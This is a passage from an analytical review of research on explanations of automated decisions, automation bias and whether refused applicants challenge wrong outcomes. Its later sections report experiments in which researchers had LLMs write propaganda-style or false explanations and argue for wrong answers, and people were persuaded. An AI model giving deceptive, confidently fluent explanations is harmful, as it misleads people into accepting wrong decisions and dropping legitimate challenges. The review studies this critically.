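Every customer who got the standard message contacted support, which is odd because some people try another card or lose interest when a shop declines their payment. INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report how the researchers selected the 16,399 refusals, so the result is hard to interpret.

Contacting support may have been the only way to unblock a purchase. Or the company's system may have opened an inquiry automatically after each standard refusal, in which case we can infer little from the 100% about anyone's willingness to complain. The problem would be worse if the company drew the comparison group from its support records, which contain only people who got in touch, and the other group from its log of messages sent. The true contact rate after the standard message could then have been 90%, or 60%, and the extra sentence might have had no effect or even prompted more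 contacts. MSI reports a significant fall in customer service calls, but the comparison behind it is fair only if both groups came from the same pool of refusals.

Even if the figures are sound, they don't show whether wrongly blocked customers stayed silent. If a tenth of the blocks were mistakes, about 234 of the customers who got the extra sentence had enough money. All of the 170 or so silent customers might be among those 234, or none might be. So the share of wrongly blocked customers who made contact may have fallen by as much as 74 percentage points, or not at all.

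According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company's purchase completion rates did not drop among customers who got the extra sentence. If contacting support helps wrongly blocked customers complete a purchase, this suggests that few of them lost out by staying silent. But the study could easily have missed a small loss. If 35 of the silent customers would have completed their purchases after calling support, their silence would have lowered the completion rate by 1.5 points. With groups of this size and a completion rate of around one half, a gap must be about 2.2 points to be distinguishable from chance.

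Support staff also took nearly two hours less, on average, to close inquiries from customers who got the extra sentence. The researchers think the sentence had calmed these customers. It may instead have discouraged customers with complicated problems from inquiring, and their inquiries would have taken longest. For that to explain the whole difference, the missing inquiries would have to have taken about 27 hours longer than the others. That is plausible only if some inquiries normally take days, so the researchers' explanation may well account for most of the difference.

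Customers also don't always contact support to challenge a decision. Some may just have wanted to know what "customer-related issues" meant. They could hardly have learned that from the extra sentence, so if they stopped asking, it wasn't because the sentence had cleared up their confusion.

### Purposes, unfair reasons and empty reasons

The researchers followed the field experiment with online studies. In one, participants took a visual perception test and got an instant verdict. Some were told where they had gone wrong, some got a general statement of purpose, and some got no explanation. When participants could retake the test, those who knew where they had gone wrong were more likely to retake it and were more satisfied than the others. When there was no retake, the specific explanation and the statement of purpose were equally satisfying, and both were more satisfying than no explanation.

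The study looked at retaking a test, which is recourse rather than a challenge, but its findings also bear on challenges. People preferred specific information to a statement of purpose only when they could use it and believed they could. An applicant who doesn't know that she can appeal may therefore not notice that her letter lacks the facts an appeal would need.

In the next study, the researchers surprised participants with extra questions at the end and varied the reason they gave. One group heard no reason, another heard about the study's scientific aims, and a third heard that the researchers had singled out certain participants to get more work from them without more pay. Participants found the scientific reason more satisfying than the exploitative one, but they preferred even the exploitative reason to none. In the last study, everyone heard why there were extra questions, and some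 also heard how the algorithm had chosen them. Participants who read that it was "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained" were the least satisfied. Those who got a plain account of the selection were no more satisfied than those who heard only the purpose.

Tomaino and colleagues also found that participants saw explanations of purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. This is worrying for someone deciding whether to challenge a refusal, because the goal of a lending policy is usually respectable and mistakes like the one in Aisha's file occur in carrying it out. INSEAD Knowledge concedes that the findings might offer "less forthcoming firms a transparency workaround".

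The unfair reason had some content, unlike the "placebic" explanations mentioned in the previous section. The term became famous through a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" explains nothing, since everybody at a photocopier has to make copies. Yet when the favour was small, people gave way about as often as they did for a real reason. When the person had a lot to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none. A refused mortgage or benefit is a serious matter, so the study gives little reason to expect that an empty explanation would satisfy people who are refused one.

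MSI calls the company's standard message placebic because "customer-related issues" explains almost nothing. The field experiment therefore compared a statement of purpose with an empty reason, and doesn't show how either would compare with giving no reason. In the online studies, statements of purpose protected satisfaction better than empty reasons or no reason did.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared letters that gave no reason, an empty reason, a general rule or a personal reason. They showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Each participant saw the same kind of letter in all three cases, either signed by an official or described as fully automated, and rated how fair the decision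 and the treatment were. In the daycare case, the empty reason was that the council allocated places under the "applicable regulations". The general rule mentioned the capacity of the chosen centres and the need for care close to home. The personal reasons added either that the mother could have had a place further away or that the centres she had chosen were full. The table shows how many points each kind of letter added on a seven-point fairness scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

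| Reason in the letter | Human official | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule, and why this person was refused | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Empty reasons did help. The phrase about regulations gave roughly a quarter of the benefit of the best personal reason when the decision was automated, and nearly half when a human made it. But when an official refused the refugee's transfer, the empty reason made no significant difference. When an official refused the student, the empty reason was rated higher than the general rule and did as well as the personal reasons. Perhaps people could find something to disagree with in the university's admission criteria but not in a phrase as vague as "applicable regulations".

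Skarlicki, Folger and Gee found that politeness without content made people more suspicious. Citing rules may not provoke that suspicion, because it sounds like office routine rather than an attempt to win people over.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm made people feel they understood it, even if they never looked at the explanation. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and warn that the false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm's decisions without good reason. A link marked "How we reached this decision" might have this effect on applicants who never click it, but whether feeling informed leads people to drop appeals is untested.

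### Why specific reasons seem fairer

In Henning and Langenbach's study, personal reasons raised fairness ratings far more than the empty reason did, and raised them most for automated decisions. Participants generally thought automated decisions were less fair than human ones. The gap was about half a point when they were given no reason, an empty reason or a general rule. It shrank to around 0.2 points with a personal reason, and was no longer statistically significant in the refugee and university cases. Overall, there was no clear difference between personal reasons that explained the refusal and those that described what would have changed it.

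An LLM can write personal reasons for thousands of people at once. But the study also shows why personal reasons could be a problem when a decision is wrong. The mother reads that the centres she chose are full. She can't see the council's records, so if a clerk has entered the wrong number of places, the letter will look the same to her. Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the reasons were true, and participants had nothing to check them against. The extra 1.2 points therefore came from the letters being specific, and an equally specific false reason would presumably have had the same effect.

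Much the same is true of the loan studies. In Langer and Valera's *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, 138 participants imagined that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. They read a letter from each bank, in random order. One letter gave no reason, two blamed the applicant's income or bank balance, and two said the chances would improve with 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan. Participants rated the bank's fairness, procedures, information and appeal as a lender higher when the letter gave any reason, and rated all four higher still when it gave advice.

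This advice is recourse, and it assumes that the bank has the applicant's correct income. The letters listed the types of data the banks had used, such as age and income, but not the values, so nobody could have checked the values for errors. Participants most liked the letters that pointed them furthest away from a challenge, but that doesn't mean the advice would have stopped them from making one, since they had no reason to think anything was wrong and no way to complain.

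Everyone saw all five letters, so the one without a reason may have looked worse than it would have on its own. Participants also saw an outdated version of one letter, which gave the bank balance as the reason instead of the size of the loan, so Langer and Valera couldn't test one of their predictions. They also expected people to prefer being told to borrow less over being told to earn more. Participants did find the advice to borrow less easier to act on, but it didn't significantly change how fair they thought the bank was, and it made the bank less attractive to them.

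Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked whether an explanation has the same effect as a right to appeal. Their 267 participants read about a fictional applicant, Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some descriptions included an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. Some said an employee checked uncertain cases. Some said Kim could submit new information or ask for a different human to decide again, while others said no challenge was possible.

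Explanations made the information Kim got seem much fairer, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors in the experiment left unexplained. They had only a partial effect on how fair the procedure seemed, mostly by making it look more consistent. The right to contest the decision strongly affected how fair the procedure seemed, accounting for 14% of the variation by the same measure. The perceived fairness of the procedure predicted perceived overall fairness more strongly than the perceived fairness of the information did, with a coefficient of .87 against .27.

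Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer. Their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The data were also about 13 times as likely if explanations did not change how much people valued the right to contest as if they did. The researchers had expected a change, because a person needs reasons to argue against. At least when rating someone else's refusal, people don't seem to value an appeal more when the applicant has an explanation to base it on.

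A right to appeal also did not make participants feel that Kim had a say. On a scale from -3 to 3, average ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from -1.84 with no appeal to -0.81 for an appeal with new information and -0.65 for one with a new decision maker, but stayed negative. In a preliminary study with 58 people, Yurrita and colleagues also asked what participants would contest. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI. Aisha objects only to a wrong entry in her file, which is a different complaint from either of these.

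### What people say they would do

Fairness ratings predict behaviour less well than they predict attitudes, as Tyler and Huo's survey showed. A few studies of algorithmic decisions have measured people's intentions as well as their feelings, but seldom whether they intended to challenge the decision.

In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked 921 Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the process was unpleasant, with interview questions that felt too personal, and the applicant was rejected. Either an AI interviewer or a human recruiter made the decision. Half the rejection letters gave no reason, and the other half said the top candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, along with experience in senior management and the industry.

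When an AI made the decision, the explanation raised average ratings on a five-point scale from 1.86 to 2.18 for the fairness of the outcome, from 1.70 to 2.10 for the process, and from 1.69 to 2.21 for personal treatment. When a human decided, it improved ratings of the process and treatment, but the change in outcome fairness, from 2.18 to 2.23, was not significant. As in the German study, explanations improved ratings more for AI decisions, which started lower. Even with the best letter, every average stayed below the middle of the scale, so applicants were less unhappy but still not persuaded that the rejection was fair.

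Malin and colleagues measured whether participants intended to recommend the company to others. With an explanation, this intention rose from 1.49 to 1.86 after an AI rejection and from 1.75 to 1.94 after a human rejection. The researchers count the increase after a human rejection as support for their prediction, although it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A company that has to keep recruiting cares about its reputation among applicants, but people's willingness to recommend an employer doesn't establish whether they would contest its decision.

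The explanation in this experiment described stronger candidates, which made it harder to imagine the applicant getting the job and so, according to fairness theory, harder to blame anyone. The comparison is therefore soothing whether or not it is accurate. An applicant whose 16 years of experience the system had misread as six would notice the error only if the letter included what the company had recorded about her.

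*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) came closer to measuring challenges, because it defines acceptance as going along with a decision without challenging it. Its six experiments, with 2,794 people, compared AI with human decision makers. In the first, business students imagined that they were interns and that either an HR manager or an HR system had settled their dispute with a colleague. Across the experiments, people who got an unfavourable decision thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to it. They saw AI as unemotional and therefore less likely to hold something against them. Reminding people that AI can be biased reduced this advantage.

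This contradicts the German and Austrian studies, where people thought AI less fair than humans. The kind of decision may explain the difference. In a quarrel between colleagues, a manager might take sides, so an unemotional judge is appealing. In hiring, people worry that a machine will overlook what is special about them. Choi and Chao varied the decision maker and not the explanation, so we can't infer from their results what a well-written letter would do. Their results do show that researchers testing letters should tell all participants the same thing about who made the decision. Otherwise, participants could react differently to a letter just because it sounds as if a person wrote it.

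A survey experiment on Americans' willingness to take legal action also points away from Choi and Chao's result. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports responses to decisions on jobs and unemployment. Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions, mainly because they thought algorithms more prone to error and less transparent. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action when an algorithm had made a problematic decision. But the question concerned decisions that were already unfair, so it measured what Felstiner and colleagues call claiming without requiring naming, which is recognizing for oneself that something has gone wrong. Such a question can't detect whether fluent explanations suppress challenges by hiding the injury.

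The next table sorts the findings by what the researchers measured.

| | Felt fairness or satisfaction | Stated intention | Actual attempt to get a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and colleagues | Higher with a purpose than with an empty reason | Not reported | Contacts 7.4% lower with a purpose |
| Henning and Langenbach | Higher with any reason, most with a personal one | Not measured | Not measured |
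| Langer and Valera | Higher with any reason, most with advice | Bank more attractive | Not measured |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Information seems fairer, procedure only partly | Not measured | Not measured |
| Malin and colleagues | Mostly higher, but not for the outcome of a human decision | More willing to recommend the firm after an AI rejection | Not measured |
| Choi and Chao | AI seems fairer than a human after a bad outcome | Less negative reaction to AI | Not measured |
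| Treyger and colleagues | Algorithms seem less fair than humans | Slightly more willing to take legal action against algorithms | Not measured |

There is good evidence that explanations affect how fair a decision feels, at least to people reading about imaginary cases. Langer and Valera note that the few earlier studies of people affected by AI decisions found effects ranging from positive to negative, partly because they compared different kinds of explanations. The larger German and Austrian samples make a positive average effect more likely. The right-hand column has only one entry, which depends on the unexplained 100%. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues did find a link between how people who lost their jobs were treated and the real claims they made, but they studied dismissals by employers and did not assign explanations at random.

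### The experiment that is missing

A brief search found no experiment that directly tests whether fluent AI explanations suppress legitimate challenges. Such an experiment would randomly assign explanations written by an LLM, include both right decisions and ones the researchers know to be wrong, and record whether the people affected challenge the decisions.

The study of blocked purchases comes nearest to answering this question. It measured what real customers did with their own money at stake, and the messages they received were assigned almost at random. But a person wrote the extra sentence, which was the same for everyone, and nobody checked which blocks were wrong. An LLM could have mentioned the item and the customer's long record of prompt payment, and offered to help with the next purchase. It is unknown whether that would have led fewer people to write in. More might have written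 in if the message had included the balance the company thought they had.

Other researchers have tested LLM explanations of right and wrong outputs, but with people who were getting advice from an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, participants answering law school admission questions recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw an LLM explanation, and from 27.5% when they saw only the answer. They could see the whole question and ignore the advice, whereas people subject to a decision usually can't see the file, and they can't ignore a refusal.

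*Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers one reason for the gap in the research. It distinguishes several ways a person can fail to contest an algorithmic decision, including not knowing why it was made and having an explanation they can't verify or challenge. Research and regulation have concentrated on the lack of explanations, and far fewer people have studied what happens to those who, like Aisha, have an explanation but no evidence to test it with. A researcher who sees opacity as the problem will naturally measure whether a letter makes a decision clearer or more acceptable, and may never ask whether the decision was right.

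The missing experiment would not need to be enormous. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that applicants appeal 30% of wrong denials without an explanation and 20% with a soothing letter. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 290 wrong denials in each group, or about 1,450 denials per group if one in five is wrong. The smaller group in the field experiment had 2,340 refusals, so that company had enough customers. The expensive part would be fully reviewing every denial, including those that nobody contested. Because it would be wrong to leave known errors in place for the sake of the data, researchers could review the cases as soon as the time for appeals had run out and then correct every mistake they found.

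A laboratory version would be cheaper. Participants could take a test with a bonus for passing, and the researchers could deliberately mark some tests wrongly. An LLM would explain each failure, and participants could give up a little of their pay to have the test marked again. The stakes would be small, and the researchers would have to pay every bonus afterwards and tell participants about the deception. They would also have to decide how much participants should know about their own performance. People who take a visual perception test have little idea whether they answered correctly, so almost any confident explanation might convince them. Aisha, however, has a bank statement in a drawer that she can check the letter against. To study people in her position, the researchers would have to give participants a copy of their own answers and record who checks them.

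## Why do people accept wrong outputs from automated systems?

Aisha has a loan statement that contradicts her bank's letter, but she may never look at it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this kind of neglect in people who work with automated systems, such as pilots and doctors. They divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong prompt despite other information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

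A pilot makes the first error by shutting down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire, and the second by letting the plane drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds. Aisha could make both by cutting her spending as the letter advises and leaving her loan papers in the drawer.

### The flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. As Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and the map were always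 right.

Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the unannounced events (2.44 of six), compared with 3% (0.18 of six) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 65% of the wrong instructions (3.92 of six), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 65% has no comparison group because the other students had no instructions to follow.

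Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, giving about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at the totals would have seen an improvement and might have missed the new errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulation in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

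### Effort, authority and responsibility

The simplest explanation is that people would rather avoid the effort of checking. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine a plane in which the computer showed a problem with one engine and the gauges showed a problem with the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would turn off. They generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges at all, rather than looked and dismissed them. The comparison isn't exact, because the students answering the written problem didn't have to handle a joystick or keep up with a flight.

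In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort needed to reject an output. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy was no worse. In the terms of the first section, the extra work raised their criterion for rejecting a figure.

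Another explanation is that people think the machine is more accurate than they are. In the simulator, students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of .59. But as a group, the students estimated that the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when it actually did so 94% of the time. Overestimating its accuracy therefore can't fully explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

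Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separate the two explanations by whether the person has seen the evidence that contradicts the system. People with weak automation bias follow the system without consulting that evidence, while those with strong automation bias know about it but follow the system anyway, out of misplaced trust. The paper also reports Skitka's view that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all the relevant data were in plain view, but that attention and effort mattered more when the data were harder to obtain.

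People may also feel that checking is partly the machine's job. Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to do less in a group than alone. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of .66). But they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already suspected. In a second experiment, Skitka gave some students a human partner to help monitor the instruments, and the pairs made as many errors as students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help either. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

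Newer studies often find lower rates. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had people decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. In rounds where they could check the answer against a guide, young members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. Participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better judges of when to trust AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less.

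*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar test in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their minds 67 times about whether a sample was above a 25% threshold, and in 38 of those cases (about 7% of all assessments) they abandoned a correct judgement. They accepted more than 7% of the AI's wrong advice, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

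Both studies asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they had already examined the evidence. The students in the simulator often hadn't done so when an instruction appeared, which may explain part of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for mistakes.

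### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations that list a model's rules or most important inputs usually don't improve people's decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026). An explanation could in principle help people catch a wrong output, because its reasoning might be visibly bad. Marusich and colleagues tested whether prose explanations written by an LLM work better.

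Half of the 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, using a table of facts such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year, using facts such as education and occupation. Everyone also saw a prediction from the LLM GPT-4o, which was right for roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the adults. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 people, rating their confidence after each answer and then learning whether it was right.

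Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned 40 participants to each of four conditions. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which the LLM wrote in its ordinary style for one group, in "a persuasive style" for another, and in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third. One explanation written under the propaganda instruction describes a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level.

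| Condition | How often people followed the AI | Participants who did better than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Baseline | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | Significantly more often | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | More often, but short of significance | 22.5% |
| Propaganda-style explanation | No clear difference | 23.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately, and neither prediction held. Only the neutral explanation clearly increased reliance. The propaganda may have been too crude to convince anyone. The type of explanation also had only a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Explanations had no substantial effect on how well people's confidence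 matched their accuracy, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also looked separately at right and wrong predictions, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. With the prediction alone, people followed the AI noticeably more often when it was right. With an explanation, they followed its wrong predictions more often too, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones.

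An explanation can lead people to accept more wrong outputs without changing their overall accuracy, as some invented rates show. Suppose the AI is right in 14 cases out of 20, and a participant follows 85% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. On average she gets 14.3 cases right. If an explanation raises those rates to 88% and 67%, she still gets 14.3 right, because her gains on the right predictions offset her losses on the wrong ones. The explanation is harmless if only average accuracy matters. But legitimate challenges concern only the wrong decisions, and she now rejects 33% of the wrong predictions instead of 40%.

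Participants also took longer to respond when they read an explanation, and the difference was significant mainly because responses to the propaganda were much slower. Timing started once the whole explanation was on the screen. The words appeared at about 16 a second on average, much faster than people read, so the measured time probably included a good deal of reading. The slower responses therefore don't show that people were thinking harder about whether the AI was right.

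Newer models were available by the time the researchers finished collecting data, so they ran the same prompts through GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The differences in tone between the three styles were broadly similar to before, and the researchers don't expect those models to change the results much. Participants could not question the LLM or ask it for more detail.

Explanations have helped people reject wrong answers in other experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, the explanation led them to accept fewer wrong answers. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to understand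 and when a correct answer earned them more money.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to do the work themselves or rely on the AI by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. An explanation helps if checking it is much easier than solving the problem alone. In many earlier experiments, checking wasn't much easier. To check an AI's account of a reading passage, for instance, people had to read the passage, which was most of the work of answering the question themselves.

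This may also explain why Marusich and colleagues found no benefit. A reader can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, but can't tell from a table of facts whether a stranger earns $108,000. The explanations mostly repeated the facts in the table and indicated which prediction they supported, so a reader could agree with every sentence and still not know whether the prediction was correct. An LLM explanation did help with the law school admission questions in the previous section, which are more like the maze because the answer follows from a text the reader can see.

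Explanations can also help by raising doubts. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to grant or refuse parole to fictional candidates. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. With the chart, they made fairer decisions and performed better at the task than when they worked alone, but the improvement in fairness over the recommendation alone was marginal. The bias figures were randomly generated, so the chart could only make people more careful in general and couldn't help them identify which recommendations to reject.

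Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing", which means making people think about a decision, for example by having them wait before they see the AI's explanation. It reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This is a reason to be wary of the satisfaction ratings in the previous section, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them find a mistake.

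### From users to people who are refused

None of these experiments involved people whom the system had refused. The participants flew simulated planes or judged strangers, and their decisions did not affect their own lives. Whether the results apply to Aisha depends on which of these differences matter.

Aisha's mortgage gives her a much stronger incentive to check than participants had in these experiments. In the maze studies, higher pay made people accept fewer wrong answers. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from a bonus, but they offered only £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants, so an average participant could expect about 7.5 pence for ten tables. If people weigh effort against gain, Aisha should search her papers when pB > C, where p is the chance she sees of finding an error that would reverse the refusal, B is what a reversal is worth to her, and C is the value she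 puts on the time and effort of searching. If a reversal is worth $5,000 and she values an evening of searching at $50, she should search if she thinks the chance is above 1%. If the letter lists her debts and she can check them in a minute, which she values at $1, the chance need only be above one in 5,000. People don't make such calculations explicitly, but a high stake can still fail to produce a check, because a letter that leaves her certain of the bank's figures brings p so close to zero that even a large B may not make her search.

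Aisha also knows things that the bank doesn't, most importantly that she has paid off her car. Participants predicting a stranger's income had no such knowledge. But Aisha may not realize that this fact matters. The students in the simulator had their gauges on the same screen as the aid, and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right, whereas nobody has told Aisha which of her papers to check or what to compare them with.

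Many decision subjects have less information than she does. They can't see the rule, the data on file or how similar applicants fared. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires accessible contrary evidence, so a person who accepts a wrong refusal without it isn't showing automation bias. Accepting the refusal may be reasonable. Warning such people against trusting computers would do little good, because they would have nothing to check.

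Beck and colleagues' results suggest that catching errors depends heavily on seeing and understanding the relevant rule. Their participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the definitions of emissions, even though the relevant rules were at the bottom of every screen. A refused applicant who has never seen the lender's rules is likely to do worse with such errors, however motivated she is.

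Distrust of algorithms also makes a challenge more likely. Beck and colleagues found that people with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more of the right figures. Among refused applicants, distrust would therefore probably increase challenges to both wrong and right decisions. Refused applicants also want the decision to be wrong, which gives them a reason for suspicion that users of AI advice lack.

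On the other hand, objecting is much harder for Aisha. A user of AI advice can usually reject it with a click. Aisha accepts the refusal by doing nothing, and to challenge it she has to write to the bank, find documents and wait. If having to type in one number makes people object less, having to fill in an appeal form could plausibly have a much larger effect.

The argument about shared responsibility is harder to apply to Aisha, because she bears the loss herself, whereas a pilot can leave part of the monitoring to the computer and share the blame with the airline. She might still assume the bank has checked the decision, particularly if its letter begins with "after carefully considering your financial position".

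Aisha also gets only one decision, and she doesn't know whether her bank gets one refusal in five wrong or one in 500. Marusich and colleagues' participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they could form some idea of how far to trust it. In Skitka's two-engine problem, people used reliability figures sensibly when they had them.

These experiments differ from real refusals in many ways, some of which would make an estimate too high and others too low, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how many wrong refusals go unchallenged. The finding that LLM explanations increase reliance is also weak evidence about decision subjects, because it was clear for only one style of explanation and because following a prediction about a stranger differs from not challenging one's own refusal.

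Two conclusions carry over better to refused applicants. First, telling people that a system can make mistakes doesn't ensure that they check it, since the students in the simulator had been told this. A line in a refusal letter saying that automated decisions may contain errors is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Second, whether an explanation helps someone find an error depends largely on whether it shows the claim alongside something they can compare it with. This should hold for a refused applicant as much as for a volunteer in a maze, because it depends on the information the reader is given, not on their role.

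## Does fluent, confident wording make wrong conclusions more convincing?

A wrong verdict from an AI changes some people's minds even when the AI gives no reason. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how much a false reason adds. They showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some of them fake. Participants rated how true each headline seemed from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of them saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". The others also saw a sentence or two supporting the label, written by GPT-3, an early LLM. About half the labels were wrong.

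A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A false explanation added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects, so the label accounted for roughly 70% of the combined effect in each case. Like the label, a refusal is a verdict, and some wrongly refused applicants would probably accept it even if the bank gave no explanation.

The paper is better known for another comparison, in which false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the result is easy to overinterpret because they counted movement in either direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a false one. If participants' initial ratings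 were mostly correct, there was more room for false explanations to change them. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that false explanations, like fake news, may have more effect because they are novel.

In an earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also asked 610 people trivia questions, such as whether a plane's black box is black. Wrong labels misled them too, but false explanations had no detectable extra effect. The researchers think people may need less convincing about things that matter little to them. If so, explanations should matter more in a mortgage refusal than in a quiz, although nobody in either group stood to lose anything.

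### Advisors who are always wrong

People could not question GPT-3 about its reasons, but in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants could argue with an advisor. In four experiments, they answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls if someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of their questions, for up to five minutes each, with the advisor. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend. The advisor was an LLM, except in the fourth experiment, where some participants talked to another person.

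When nobody told participants which answers were correct, the LLM's record made no difference. In the second experiment, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants in the last conversation, which was about a question they were unsure of. An LLM that had been right four times persuaded 90%. For the third experiment, the researchers picked questions that participants had answered correctly and were about 95% sure of. Without feedback, the LLM with the bad record still persuaded 48% of them to give up the right answer. With feedback after each conversation, it persuaded only 21%.

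Refused applicants get no such feedback. Unless Aisha challenges the bank's refusal, she will probably never learn that it was wrong, so the error will give her no reason to doubt the bank's next letter.

Jones and colleagues also compared how often advisors succeeded with right and wrong answers. They counted a success when a participant who had first disagreed with the advisor chose its answer after the conversation.

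| Conversations counted | Advisor | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last, all four experiments | LLM | 81% | 71% |
| First and last, fourth experiment | Human | 59% | 34% |
| Last only, fourth experiment | LLM | 78% | 63% |
| Last only, fourth experiment | Human | 65% | 33% |

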